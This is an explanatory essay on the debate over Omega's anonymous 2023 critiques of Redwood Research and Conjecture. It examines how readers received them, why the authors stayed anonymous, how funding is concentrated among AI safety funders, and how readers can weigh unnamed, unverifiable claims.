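# The Debate over Omega's Anonymous Criticism of AI Safety Organizations

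## What Omega published and how readers received it

In 2023 an account named Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research, in Berkeley, and Conjecture, in London. Both organizations work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A small group of authors used Omega as a shared pseudonym across the posts and did not reveal who they were. Readers argued about whether the criticisms were right and whether people who make such criticisms should have to sign their names.

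### The organizations and the sites

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members took an early interest in the dangers of AI and provided much of the early funding and staff for AI safety. They hold their public debates on the EA Forum. LessWrong, an older site, is used by the related "rationalist" community, whose members write about how to reason well and very often about AI. Many people read both sites, and authors often post the same text on each. Readers vote posts up or down, with votes from established users counting for more, and the total is the post's karma.

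Redwood started in 2021 as a non-profit that ran experiments on AI models. It depended on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety in 2023. In the first of its *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the money went to Constellation, a shared office of some 30,000 square feet that Redwood ran in Berkeley. Staff of Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and several safety groups worked there.

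Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 as a for-profit company to do safety research, mainly on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Omega's second post in the series, also titled *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), put Conjecture's funding at roughly $10 million, most of it from venture capitalists, and its staff at 22 or more. Conjecture recruited heavily among effective altruists, but the movement's main funders had given it much less than it asked for.

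Governance was a sensitive subject that year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest donors to EA causes and had invested in Conjecture. FTX's charitable fund had granted Redwood $6.6 million that Redwood never received. Many effective altruists wondered afterwards why nobody had examined the people in charge more closely. On *Omega's Shortform*, the account's page of brief notes, one reader disagreed strongly with both critiques but still wanted more people to scrutinize organizations, "especially post-FTX".

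### Two critiques, a late introduction and two missing posts

Omega posted the Redwood critique on the EA Forum at the end of March 2023 and the Conjecture critique in June. It did not publish an introduction to the series until 18 July, and it had not explained in either critique why it was writing. When a reader complained about this under the Conjecture post, Omega replied that newcomers to AI safety tend to apply to the most prominent organizations, and that prominence comes from funding, press coverage and volume of output. It said that people who knew of problems at these organizations discussed them privately, where junior people could not hear. Omega wanted job-seekers to have the same information.

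Omega chose its targets by size. The series page, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, limits the series to organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding. Omega argued that an organization this large can spare the staff to answer a few volunteers, and said it would not put an individual or a small group through the same scrutiny. It left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, because others had already criticized them at length. Conjecture was a borderline choice by Omega's own figures, because the only funding Omega knew of was the roughly $10 million from 2022.

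In the Redwood post, Omega promised a critique of Constellation and Open Philanthropy. In the Conjecture post, it promised one of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models and also does safety research. Neither critique appeared. The introduction is the newest post on Omega's EA Forum profile and is listed first on its LessWrong profile. The account's short notes open with a message that Omega is taking a "short break" from writing criticisms. A reader replied to Omega that they were sorry to see the series lapse.

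The work had been slow and unpaid. After the Conjecture post, Omega described many lost weekends, a technical co-author with little time, and the difficulty of recruiting people for anonymous work that attracts so much pushback. Whatever the reason, the series ended without covering its most powerful intended subjects, the main funder and a leading AI company.

### The charges

Omega thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega likened to having just finished a doctorate. Omega connected this gap to disruptive changes of direction and singled out a failed attempt to build a system that would never continue a text with someone getting injured. Academic researchers had been failing at similar problems for almost a decade, and Omega thought that reading their papers more closely would have saved Redwood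 time and money. Omega also faulted Redwood for talking too little to academic researchers. Academic conferences had accepted only two of its papers, and much of its other work was unpublished or sat on a forum that few outsiders read. Omega considered Redwood's output weak for the money and rated its best paper no higher than one that two independent researchers had mostly produced themselves. The fair comparison is with the $14 million that went to Redwood's own operations, since the other $7 million paid for the office. Drawing on conversations with current and former staff and with people who used Constellation, Omega alleged abrupt dismissals, frequent burnout, trial periods of up to four months, and a lack of diversity that had put some people off working there. Omega also suggested that personal and board ties had made Open Philanthropy too generous, but was still cautiously optimistic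 about Redwood's future.

Omega was harder on Conjecture. It judged most of the company's public research to be of low quality, with unclear hypotheses and selective evidence, and doubted that all of it together would make one paper for an academic workshop, a fairly modest standard. It also questioned the character and trustworthiness of Leahy, the chief executive, drawing partly on public records. As an undergraduate in 2019, Leahy had announced a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, that proved weaker than even the smallest of OpenAI's versions; he later publicly admitted the errors. He had also gone from championing the open release of models to running a company with one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. The most serious allegations came from people Omega would not name, who said that Conjecture stressed products to investors and safety to the safety community, and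 that it exaggerated its standing when dealing with government. Omega also objected that the company had grown from four people to at least 22 before it had promising results. It saw no clear plan for when profit and safety conflicted, given that the founders held most of the votes and investors owned about a third of the shares. Conjecture, which saw a draft, called the critique a hit piece.

Omega at first flatly advised people against working at Conjecture, as the LessWrong copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) shows. Within days, Omega softened this on the EA Forum to a general preference for working at most other safety organizations. Omega also opposed further funding for Conjecture until it dealt with Omega's concerns.

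### What readers made of it

Omega was happy with the response to its Redwood post but found the response to its Conjecture post much more hostile than expected. Several commenters thought Omega was far too confident. Others asked why it wrote critiques instead of balanced evaluations. Omega replied that organizations already make the positive case for themselves, in public announcements and in private pitches to recruits and funders.

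One long exchange under the Conjecture post concerned hits-based research, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. A commenter argued that people should judge such work by its process rather than its early output, since most of it is expected to fail, and that Conjecture had responded sensibly to weak early results by trying new ideas faster. Another reader asked how a funder could then ever turn anyone down. Omega shared this concern, saying that researchers need time to explore but that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to commit to speculative research. This seems right, though it leaves open how many failures a funder should expect before the first success.

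The two commenters also disagreed about the advice to job-seekers. The defender of hits-based work thought that a public warning against an employer needs very strong evidence. The other replied that every organization advertises itself, while almost nobody gains by publishing criticism, and that an organization will point out mistakes in a warning but not in praise. This commenter concluded that if the standard of proof differs at all, it should be lower for warnings. The defender eventually agreed to hold warnings and praise to the same standard, and their remaining objection was mainly to Omega's wording.

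Readers noticed early that the two sites were scoring the posts very differently. Commenters recorded these figures:

| Post and time of count | EA Forum karma | LessWrong karma |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, June 2023 | 338 | 1 (12 votes) |
| Conjecture, first count, June 2023 | 113 (80 votes) | 13 (66 votes) |
| Conjecture, later count | 154 | 24 |

One commenter's "pet theory" was that LessWrong readers took Conjecture's side because it is culturally closer to the rationalists than almost any other safety group. Another added that Conjecture expects powerful AI soon and rates the chance of catastrophe as high, which made criticism of it feel like criticism of rationalists. A sceptic pointed out that Conjecture is in London, far from the community's centre around San Francisco, and that Leahy has spoken of not fitting in with rationalist culture. This reader suggested that the two communities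 might view criticism differently, since the Redwood post showed a gap as well. Omega attributed that gap to having posted the Redwood critique on LessWrong several weeks late.

The Redwood figures are therefore nearly useless for comparing the sites, since only twelve people voted on the LessWrong post, which was no longer news. Redwood would otherwise have been a good test of whether loyalty to Conjecture explained the LessWrong scores. If it did, a critique of another organization should have scored better there. The Anthropic post might have provided another test, but it was never published.

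The Conjecture figures are more informative. Similar numbers of people voted on each site, so LessWrong readers did not just ignore the post. But a net score of 13 from 66 votes could mean an even split or a few heavily weighted votes cancelling many light ones. An upvote also does not necessarily mean agreement. One reader told Omega that they had upvoted the Conjecture post because such critiques are healthy, but in the same comment called it judgemental and too invasive of privacy. In the discussion of *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the series, someone proposed scoring agreement separately from karma for posts like these. The text also changed, so anyone who voted on the EA Forum after mid-June read milder advice than the first voters had. Even an accurate count of agreement would have measured the opinions of people who mostly could not test the confidential claims.

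Anonymity raises three separate questions, which commenters often treated as one. The first is the risk to the critic. Omega wrote that signing its work would be professionally unwise, and whether that fear was reasonable depends on who controls jobs and grants in a small field. The second is whether readers can check the claims. A commenter on the Conjecture post remarked that the writers, their sources and the policymakers in question were all anonymous, which left outsiders with very little basis for judging whether Conjecture had hurt the cause of AI safety in government. The third is fairness to the people criticized. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* invoked a right to face one's accuser. It was apparently posted from a burner account, one made for a single post so that nobody can trace it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A critic in real danger may still be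 wrong, and anyone can count Redwood's conference papers without knowing who first complained about them. Even if a charge is true and its source has every reason to hide, the person it names may have no fair chance to answer it.

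## Why the authors hid their names

Omega explained its anonymity only briefly. It said that signing would be professionally unwise, and told a reader under the Conjecture instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that the authors had given up any credit for their work "in order to protect against retaliation". It described its main authors as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the EA community. Omega did not mention any specific threat, and its case for anonymity depends on how people in AI safety get jobs and grants.

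### How criticism could cost someone a career

A researcher who signs a harsh critique of Redwood might need a job or a grant a year later, and there are few places to apply. When Omega suggested alternatives to Conjecture, it named three non-profits (one of them Redwood), the alignment teams at three AI companies, and four academics. Grants could be even harder to find for a newcomer outside a university. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that for much technical safety research the fund was "the most obvious and sometimes only place people apply to".

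Whoever reads the application then asks around. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone familiar than to check a stranger. This can hurt a critic even if nobody keeps a blacklist. When there are plenty of good applicants, one lukewarm remark about somebody's judgement may be enough to get them rejected, and they will never hear about it. The two commenters who argued about hits-based research had both privately advised people against working at particular organizations, and people in the field could pass on warnings about individuals the same way.

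Redwood was especially awkward to criticize because it was so close to Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all its money. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, for which the funder paid Redwood. Omega also reported that two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a board member was married to another. These ties would worry critics, who might have to ask for money from people close to those they had criticized.

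Commenters disagreed about how bad this was. One pointed out that funders often take board seats, and that people had blamed FTX's investors for not having any. Another called the personal relationships "incredibly problematic" and asked whether they had overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced those grants. Omega's list shows an opportunity for favouritism, which is a good reason to want rules about conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone used it.

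Redwood also influenced who entered the field. An employee of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that Redwood's training programs and other outreach had been her group's biggest source of hires. She meant this as praise, but it suggests how far a bad reputation at Redwood might spread. About ten people told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer at Constellation, including over lunch. Omega thought they were trying to match what they believed funders and senior leaders wanted. A commenter called Larks objected that every workplace puts some pressure on people to behave in certain ways, and the ARC Evals employee said she had never felt any need to defer.

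Conjecture had fewer friends among EA funders, but newcomers had reasons to stay on good terms with it too. It was the fiscal sponsor (the legal and financial host) of the London branches of MATS and ARENA, which train people for AI safety research. Omega thought the programs did good overall but warned of a "chilling effect" in which people who wanted a place might hesitate to criticize Conjecture. It suggested that the programs employ their staff through a commercial payroll service instead. Transformer has since reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that the program was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. An applicant facing those odds would have good reason to avoid even a small disadvantage, though Omega did not point to anyone who had kept quiet.

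Omega was itself willing to use informal pressure. It asked readers to reconsider the ways they lent Conjecture legitimacy, such as giving it stalls at career fairs, inviting its staff to events and recommending it as an employer. Omega said it did not want people to shun the company, but it was trying to lower Conjecture's standing through many small decisions by other people, much like what it feared would happen to its own authors. The main difference is that Omega gave its reasons in public, where Conjecture could answer them.

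### Whether some repercussions are fair

JWS, a commenter on the Conjecture post, disliked the anonymity but accepted that it is sometimes necessary. JWS wrote that it would be "not wholly unjustified" for the authors to suffer for publishing prominent and very negative assessments if those turned out to be inaccurate. JWS did not claim to know whether Omega was wrong.

It is fair to distinguish between punishing someone for accurate criticism and holding a careless attack against them. A careless attack reveals something about its author's judgement, which a future employer can reasonably take into account. But authors have to decide whether to sign before they know which response they will face. Many of Omega's charges were opinions about the quality of research or a chief executive's character, and it is hard to imagine an event that would plainly prove them right or wrong. In practice,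 employers and funders, including some that Omega had criticised, would decide whether the critique had been careless.

Anonymity can protect careful critics when they make mistakes. Omega had described Redwood's chief technology officer as having a limited background in machine learning research. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, replied that this person was as good as a research scientist at a top university. Some of Omega's contributors then changed their minds. If they had signed the post, people at Redwood might have remembered the insult longer than they remembered that it had been corrected.

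People check their work more carefully when their own reputation is at stake. A lasting pseudonym preserves some of that incentive, because readers who catch Omega in an error will trust its next post less. But the authors can abandon the name whenever they like, and if they stop after two critiques, losing readers' trust will matter little to them.

JWS's distinction also leaves out criticism that is accurate but reveals confidential information. Conjecture accused Omega of relying on confidential 2022 discussions with grantmakers. Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions, though it removed two details that Conjecture might have had in mind. If a critic had broken a promise of confidentiality, some consequences might be fair even if the criticism was accurate.

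### Critics who used their names

Some people did criticize powerful organizations openly in these threads. Steinhardt wrote under the Redwood post that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund several academics he considered obvious choices, and he blamed a bias against academia. Omega had listed Steinhardt's own lab among those Open Philanthropy supported, with $1.1 million over three years.

Steinhardt, a grantee, publicly accused the largest funder in the field of bias, and one of its grantmakers replied in public. The grantmaker explained that Steinhardt had sent a list of academics in late 2022, when the grantmaker was working full-time on applications from people who had lost funding in the FTX collapse. The grantmaker had not decided against anyone on the list, admitted that it would have been better to contact some of them by February, and planned to talk to several soon.

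Steinhardt's case is evidence against the idea that any criticism of a funder is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk to junior people. He had a university post, Open Philanthropy already knew his opinion, and he praised Redwood in the same comment. People who risk less by signing are also more likely to sign, so critics who give their names are probably safer than those who don't.

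The exchange also shows why exclusion would be hard to detect. The academics on Steinhardt's list weren't approached for months because one grantmaker was busy. If one of them had been a known critic of Redwood, outsiders couldn't have told whether the grantmaker was too busy or was displeased by the criticism.

When one of the people running Constellation's office asked for feedback by email, Neel Nanda, a researcher who liked the place, suggested that an anonymous form might draw more negative feedback. The organizer agreed. Under the Conjecture post, another commenter said they had been thinking of writing their own critique but no longer needed to, and listed their concerns in a comment instead. Omega may therefore have taken the place of at least one other critic.

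### Fear and proof

Other critics of the movement also hid their names. *Doing EA Better*, a very long critique of effective altruism from January 2023, said that many people agreed with its writers but kept quiet for fear of losing careers and funding. Steinhardt, using his own name, agreed with most of the critique, offered to help its writers and promised to protect their anonymity. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, which demanded that Omega disclose its interests, was also unsigned.

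More recent examples come from disputes with AI companies. A former OpenAI employee who described the company's review of research papers to Transformer asked for anonymity because they were concerned about professional retaliation. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that many non-profit leaders also asked for anonymity to protect their groups. These leaders were worried about OpenAI and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, so their requests are weak evidence of how safety funders treat critics.

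All of this is evidence that people fear retaliation, but none of these people pointed to a particular grant or job that someone had lost for accurate criticism of an AI safety organization. Omega's case can't provide an example, because nobody can retaliate against authors they can't identify. A survey could show how many people hold back criticism, but not whether their fear is justified. Finding that out would require former grantmakers to describe how they treated critics, or a comparison of how known critics fared with how similar applicants who weren't known critics did.

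It was still reasonable for the authors to hide their names, because even a small chance of losing access to the field's few funders and employers outweighed the little credit they would have earned by signing. But their caution does not show that Redwood or Open Philanthropy would have punished them. Redwood's chief executive publicly thanked the authors and shared many of their concerns.

### Funding since 2023

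The field now has more money and more funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a grantmaking platform, gives these estimates for AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
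| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All others listed | about $32 million | about $138 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026. Both numbers are rough because some money appears in more than one row, and the $1 billion seems to cover other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

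The funders are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The second-largest funder expected in 2026 is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its funding will not reassure OpenAI's critics. Newcomers can now get small grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has made more than 1,200, almost all in 2026. But Coefficient Giving is a major backer of BlueDot and has handed over its own program for people changing careers. The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August that it was closing, and a smaller fund has replaced it.

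Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that the number of funders matters less than whether anyone could replace a group's main funder. Often nobody could, he writes, so one program officer's decision can determine whether an organization survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he sells advice to donors and runs his own fund. His anecdote suggests that people adjust their plans to the funder's expected opinion without being asked, which could hurt a critic even if everyone at Coefficient Giving were fair. It doesn't show that the funder punishes anyone. Redwood remains close to the funder, with Manifund listing a recent grant to it of more than $70 million over two years.

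Funders sometimes act on what people say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its grant recommendation for one researcher over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Nothing in Manifund's account suggests the statements criticized an AI safety organization, so this is not an example of what Omega feared. The fund also announced its decision, so others could question it.

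That same month, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three can argue back because they know who dismissed them and what reason the company gave, while a critic whom a whole field quietly avoids may never find out about it.

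## What readers can do with claims they cannot check

Omega's posts mix public facts, expert judgments and confidential testimony, often in the same paragraph, and anonymity affects each differently. Anyone can look up a public fact, such as the size of a grant, so the author's anonymity hardly matters. For an expert judgment, such as the view that Redwood's research was weak for the money, readers cannot use the author's record to see how good that person's judgment usually is. Readers have almost no way to check confidential testimony about life inside an office, because they know neither the witness nor the person passing the story on.

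### Facts and expert judgments

The Redwood post originally said that Open Philanthropy had given Redwood far more than any other non-profit lab it funded. Yafah Edelman, a commenter, replied that this was false, because OpenAI was still a non-profit when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, 50% more than Redwood had received. The Omega author who answered had not known that OpenAI was ever a non-profit, and Omega added the exception within days. Edelman had linked to the grant, so readers could check it themselves.

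Edelman also objected to the statement that Redwood's funding was very high compared with other labs, since OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each received hundreds of millions of dollars. Omega stood by the statement because it thought the fair comparison was with other non-profits and academic groups. Both sides agreed about the sums, so the dispute was over which labs belonged in the comparison, and readers can judge that from the reasons each side gave.

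Technical judgments are harder for readers to check. Omega had compared Redwood's best paper with work by independent researchers. One of them replied that he was flattered but found the argument "poor and somewhat unfair", partly because he thought another Redwood project was about as good as the one Omega had picked. A reader with no training in machine learning can't settle this, and would normally ask whether the researcher or Omega's technical author had been right more often before. Readers could look up the researcher's published work but not the technical author's, because that author was anonymous.

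*The ethics of posting*, a 2023 piece by a pseudonymous EA Forum user, similarly says that readers can judge an abstract argument without knowing who wrote it. Mathematicians, for example, once accepted a proof by an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. But people who use their expertise as part of an argument need to demonstrate it. An anonymous critic can partly make up for unverified expertise by showing more of their reasoning. JWS, who had disliked Omega's anonymity, said that more technical detail about Conjecture's research would probably have been the most convincing evidence.

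### Ten people and Constellation

Omega originally reported that "About 10+ people (5 Constellation members)" had mentioned social pressure to defer or act a certain way at the office. Larks called this so broad as to be "effectively meaningless", since it could cover a rule about wiping down the exercise machines. Readers could not tell whether what Omega described was bad or completely typical.

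Omega agreed the claim was hard to judge and said it was trying to describe a general atmosphere. It thought the pressure was worse than at Open Philanthropy's own offices or at Lightcone, another shared workspace. It then edited the post to mention lunchtime conversations and to admit that the complaint was vague.

The new wording was better, but Omega still didn't say how many people it had asked. Five unhappy members would be alarming out of six but might be normal for an office of a hundred. Omega also didn't say how it had found these people, and someone known to be collecting complaints tends to hear from people who have them. About half of the ten were not members of Constellation, and readers don't know how much time they had spent there.

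Omega corrected some of its confidential material. On 31 March it removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting because the "primary contributor" to the passage said the incident had happened somewhere other than Constellation. Only someone who knew the incident could have found this mistake, unlike the one about OpenAI, which any reader could have found. The note about the edit also suggests that much of the passage came through one person.

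Other commenters described their own experiences. The ARC Evals employee who had never felt any need to defer said she was very comfortable at Constellation as a woman. She added that she was socially close to Redwood, happy to hold her ground, and sometimes oblivious to things that bothered others. Someone who had worked at Redwood called the experience awful, mainly because of the abrupt dismissals and lack of support that Omega described, and had not known that others had gone through the same thing. Another commenter had learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short-term contract early, and then got no answer from several staff. After speaking to Redwood's chief technology officer, they attributed this to a communication problem.

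These accounts can all be true, because an office may be pleasant for a confident person with friends there and uncomfortable for a visitor who hopes to be hired. The best corroboration of the criticism of Redwood's management came from its chief executive, who wrote that research output was too low and that weak management was a substantial part of the reason, even though he had an incentive to say the opposite. No comparable admission supports the claim about pressure at lunch.

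### How much an unnamed report should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a source's record is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some charge against an employer is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then hears a report supporting the charge. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the report if the charge is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the charge is false)

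| What the reader hears (invented numbers) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report, three times likelier if the charge is true | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| One report from a source with a known record, twelve times likelier if the charge is true | 12 to 4 | 75% |
| Three independent reports, each three times likelier if the charge is true | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Three people repeating one report that is three times likelier if the charge is true | 3 to 4 | 43% |

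The known source changes the reader's estimate more because a careful person seldom passes on false stories. Larks's objection follows the same reasoning. If people at almost any office would report some pressure to conform, such a report is about as likely whether or not Constellation had a problem, so the reader's estimate should stay close to 20%.

Each additional report of a claim adds its full weight only if it would have arisen independently of the others. If three friends all heard a story from the same colleague, the second and third would repeat it whether it was true or false, so their reports add nothing to the first. Most cases fall in between. The people who talked to Omega about Constellation had been in the same building and may have discussed it with each other, so ten of their accounts are better evidence than one, but much weaker than accounts from ten people who didn't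 know each other.

Two commenters on the Conjecture instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gave conflicting accounts of what it was like to work there. One had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked at Conjecture or considered it, and none was positive. A current employee then asked six colleagues, and all six said they enjoyed working there and had grown in the job. Each commenter had heard only from their own acquaintances. Unhappy people leave and tell outsiders why, while those who stay are usually happier and may not want to complain to a colleague. A reader should therefore treat these dozen or so opinions as closer to two pieces of evidence than to twelve independent ones.

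### Asking people you trust

JWS thought anonymity had hurt Omega most where its evidence was ambiguous, as with the allegation that Conjecture had damaged the cause of AI safety among British policymakers. The people behind Omega might have earned a good deal of trust through their work in the field, but JWS pointed out that this trust "can't be used to vouch for these claims". Readers could judge them only by their pseudonym, which had just two critiques behind it. With the invented numbers, a reader who knew their work might be right to move from 20% to 75% on their report, but a reader who knows only the pseudonym can move only to 43%.

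Omega replied that it believed its sources had high integrity and was frustrated that it could not share more. It advised anyone thinking of working with Conjecture to speak to people they trusted and draw their own conclusions, and added similar advice to the post. It also told a commenter that it would be reasonable to discount its claims about Conjecture's investors, because it could not disclose the evidence.

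This is good advice for someone who already knows people in AI safety, but Omega wrote the series to help newcomers who were left out of private conversations. Newcomers could write to former employees, whose names often appear on research papers. But a former employee has little reason to confide in a stranger, especially about an organization whose goodwill they may still need. The organization could put an applicant in touch with staff, but it would choose which staff they spoke to.

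A newcomer would do better to ask the organization specific questions. A commenter under the Redwood post asked whether Redwood had ever dismissed someone for becoming less productive after a personal crisis, what leave it offered, and whether it warned people and gave them a chance to improve before dismissing them. An employer can answer such questions without knowing who complained, and an applicant can ask for the answers in writing. This works for conditions of employment, but not for what a company told an investor or an official in private.

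Even people with contacts could not settle the investor claim. The commenter who defended hits-based research had asked current and former Conjecture staff, and got the impression that the company was very open with investors about its safety motives. Omega said its sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. The commenter concluded that some of the accounts were incompatible and could not say which were right. Omega then clarified that it was accusing Conjecture only of giving investors the impression that it was mainly a product company, not of hiding its interest in safety. That is a milder charge, and honest people at the same meeting could easily have formed different impressions.

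On Omega's page of short notes, another reader doubted that the average forum user could judge the personal matters in the Conjecture post. That seems right for readers with no contacts. They can treat the allegations as a reason to ask more questions before accepting a job, but they don't have enough evidence to conclude that the allegations are true.

### What the authors stood to gain

Omega warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain, personally or professionally, from the critiques, but it did not say what they might gain. Omega recommended some employers over others and argued that certain other labs could use more funding, so a tie between an author and one of those labs would be a conflict of interest. There is no evidence of such a tie, but readers could not rule one out.

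Omega's descriptions of its authors also varied. The LessWrong copy of the Redwood post listed two technical AI safety researchers, one senior and one junior, and others who had spent significant time in the Bay Area community. The July introduction listed only one technical researcher among the series' main authors, though it said others had contributed to some posts. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the earlier one covered a single post. But readers cannot tell how many qualified people supported a given technical judgment, or whether the same people wrote both critiques.

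The LessWrong text called an author with more than four years' experience "senior", although in the same post Omega compared a Redwood researcher's four years at OpenAI to having just finished a doctorate. There may be an innocent explanation, since AI safety is a younger field than machine learning and "more than four" could mean many more. If the author had been named, readers could have compared the two careers directly.

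Conjecture's complaint about confidential discussions was more serious. It said most of the critique came from material it had shared in August 2022 with FTX's charitable fund and about 15 "regrantors", people who could recommend grants from the fund. Conjecture alleged that either someone had leaked this material to the authors or one of the authors had taken part in the process. Either way, it said, this broke a mutual agreement to keep the discussions confidential.

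Omega said that more than 90% of its critique was public information and its own views, and that its allegations about how Conjecture presented itself had not come from private discussions. But it also said that it had formed its views partly through conversations with Conjecture and others in the field, so the 90% includes some private material. Omega deleted a reference to a conversation about Conjecture's original research priorities and some figures on Conjecture's growth plans, but did not say how it had learned these details. Conjecture offered to publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed, which would have let readers compare it with Omega's critique.

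### A panel to vet anonymous critics

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* called on Omega to immediately disclose all its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. Its writer accepted that anonymity can help whistleblowers and be useful for very sensitive subjects, but thought Omega had mixed facts with subjective judgments, gossip and slander. The writer suggested that a small panel of highly trusted people from different organizations could review an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and biases.

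A commenter noticed that the writer had apparently created a burner account to criticize a pseudonymous account with only a few posts. The commenter argued that if people were afraid to do even that, they feared speaking openly more than the commenter had expected, and Omega's choice to be anonymous looked justified. The writer saw no inconsistency and offered to be verified if someone set up a procedure. This answer is fair because the case for a panel does not depend on who makes it. The burner account is evidence that people are afraid to speak openly, but it does not show that anyone has faced retaliation.

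The writer had also shown that some disclosure is possible without giving a name, by stating in the post that they did not work for or fund Redwood, Conjecture or Anthropic and were not a close associate of those organizations' staff. Omega could have made similar statements. Readers would have had to take them on trust, but a panel could have checked them.

The proposal did not go into detail, but the critics could give their names and evidence to a panel of two or three members who had promised confidentiality. The members would confirm the critics' work history and check whether jobs, grants or relationships gave the critics a stake in the outcome. They would speak to any sources who agreed, and find out who had seen an event and who had only heard about it. They would then publish a short signed statement. For the Constellation claim, they might report how many people Omega had approached,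 how many had complained, and how many of the complaints were first-hand. The panel would not need to decide whether Constellation was a good place to work.

Such a panel would be hard to staff, because AI safety was a small field in 2023. Many people who understood Redwood had worked at Constellation or received money from Open Philanthropy, or hoped to. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, had staff at Constellation too. Outsiders such as lawyers or retired academics would have fewer ties and could check a critic's employment or count witnesses, but they would struggle to judge the research. A detailed statement from the panel might also expose the critic. If it reported that one author had once applied for a job at Redwood, people there might work out who it was. Critics who fear the leading figures in a field may also not want to give their names to a panel made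 up of those figures.

Individuals already do some of this work informally. *The ethics of posting* recommends that people unwilling to sign an accusation ask a trusted third party to act for them or endorse it. Its writer knew of many private reports to such people that had led to action, but could not recall a fully anonymous accusation on the Forum that had. A commenter disagreed and cited a man whom a rationalist organization had defended until anonymous accounts of his behaviour became public. The writer answered that well-connected people, the writer included, had known who wrote those accounts. Insiders could therefore judge the accounts by their authors' records, while everyone else had to rely on the insiders.

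Another commenter thought an anonymous accusation was useful mainly for getting others to speak. People who had each seen one worrying incident might recognize a pattern, and somebody respected might then investigate. The first part happened under the Redwood post, when the unhappy former employee learned that others had similar stories. But the former employee also posted anonymously, so readers gained another account they could not check.

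### The moderators' label and the Forum's rules

Below that former employee's comment, the moderator Lorenzo Buonanno posted a notice that the EA Forum's moderators were starting to add to such anonymous content. It said that anyone can easily create an anonymous account and post uncorroborated claims, and that this does not make the claims false, but readers should wait for serious evidence before changing their minds much. Buonanno added that the moderators did not want to remove all such posts, because airing these issues is sometimes important. He later edited the notice to make clear that it was not singling out this comment.

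The moderators had been working on related rules that year. In *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum*, Lizka (2023) wrote for the moderation team that whether users may share personal details depends on how sensitive, relevant and already public those details are. The moderators announced the plan for warning notices in a comment under that post. One reader there opposed suppressing unverified rumours, arguing that more rumours might have helped before the FTX scandal and that many bad stories are unverifiable by nature. The notice largely avoids this objection because it leaves the rumour in place. But the same warning on every anonymous accusation can't help readers tell which are true.

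The EA Forum's current guide allows pseudonyms and lets one person hold several accounts. Users may not impersonate anyone, reveal the real name of someone who wants to stay anonymous, vote on the same post from more than one account, or use several accounts to repeat the same opinion. The guide discourages routine use of throwaway accounts and recommends memorable names over ones like "AnonymousAccount123". If moderators ban a pseudonymous account, the ban applies to the person behind it.

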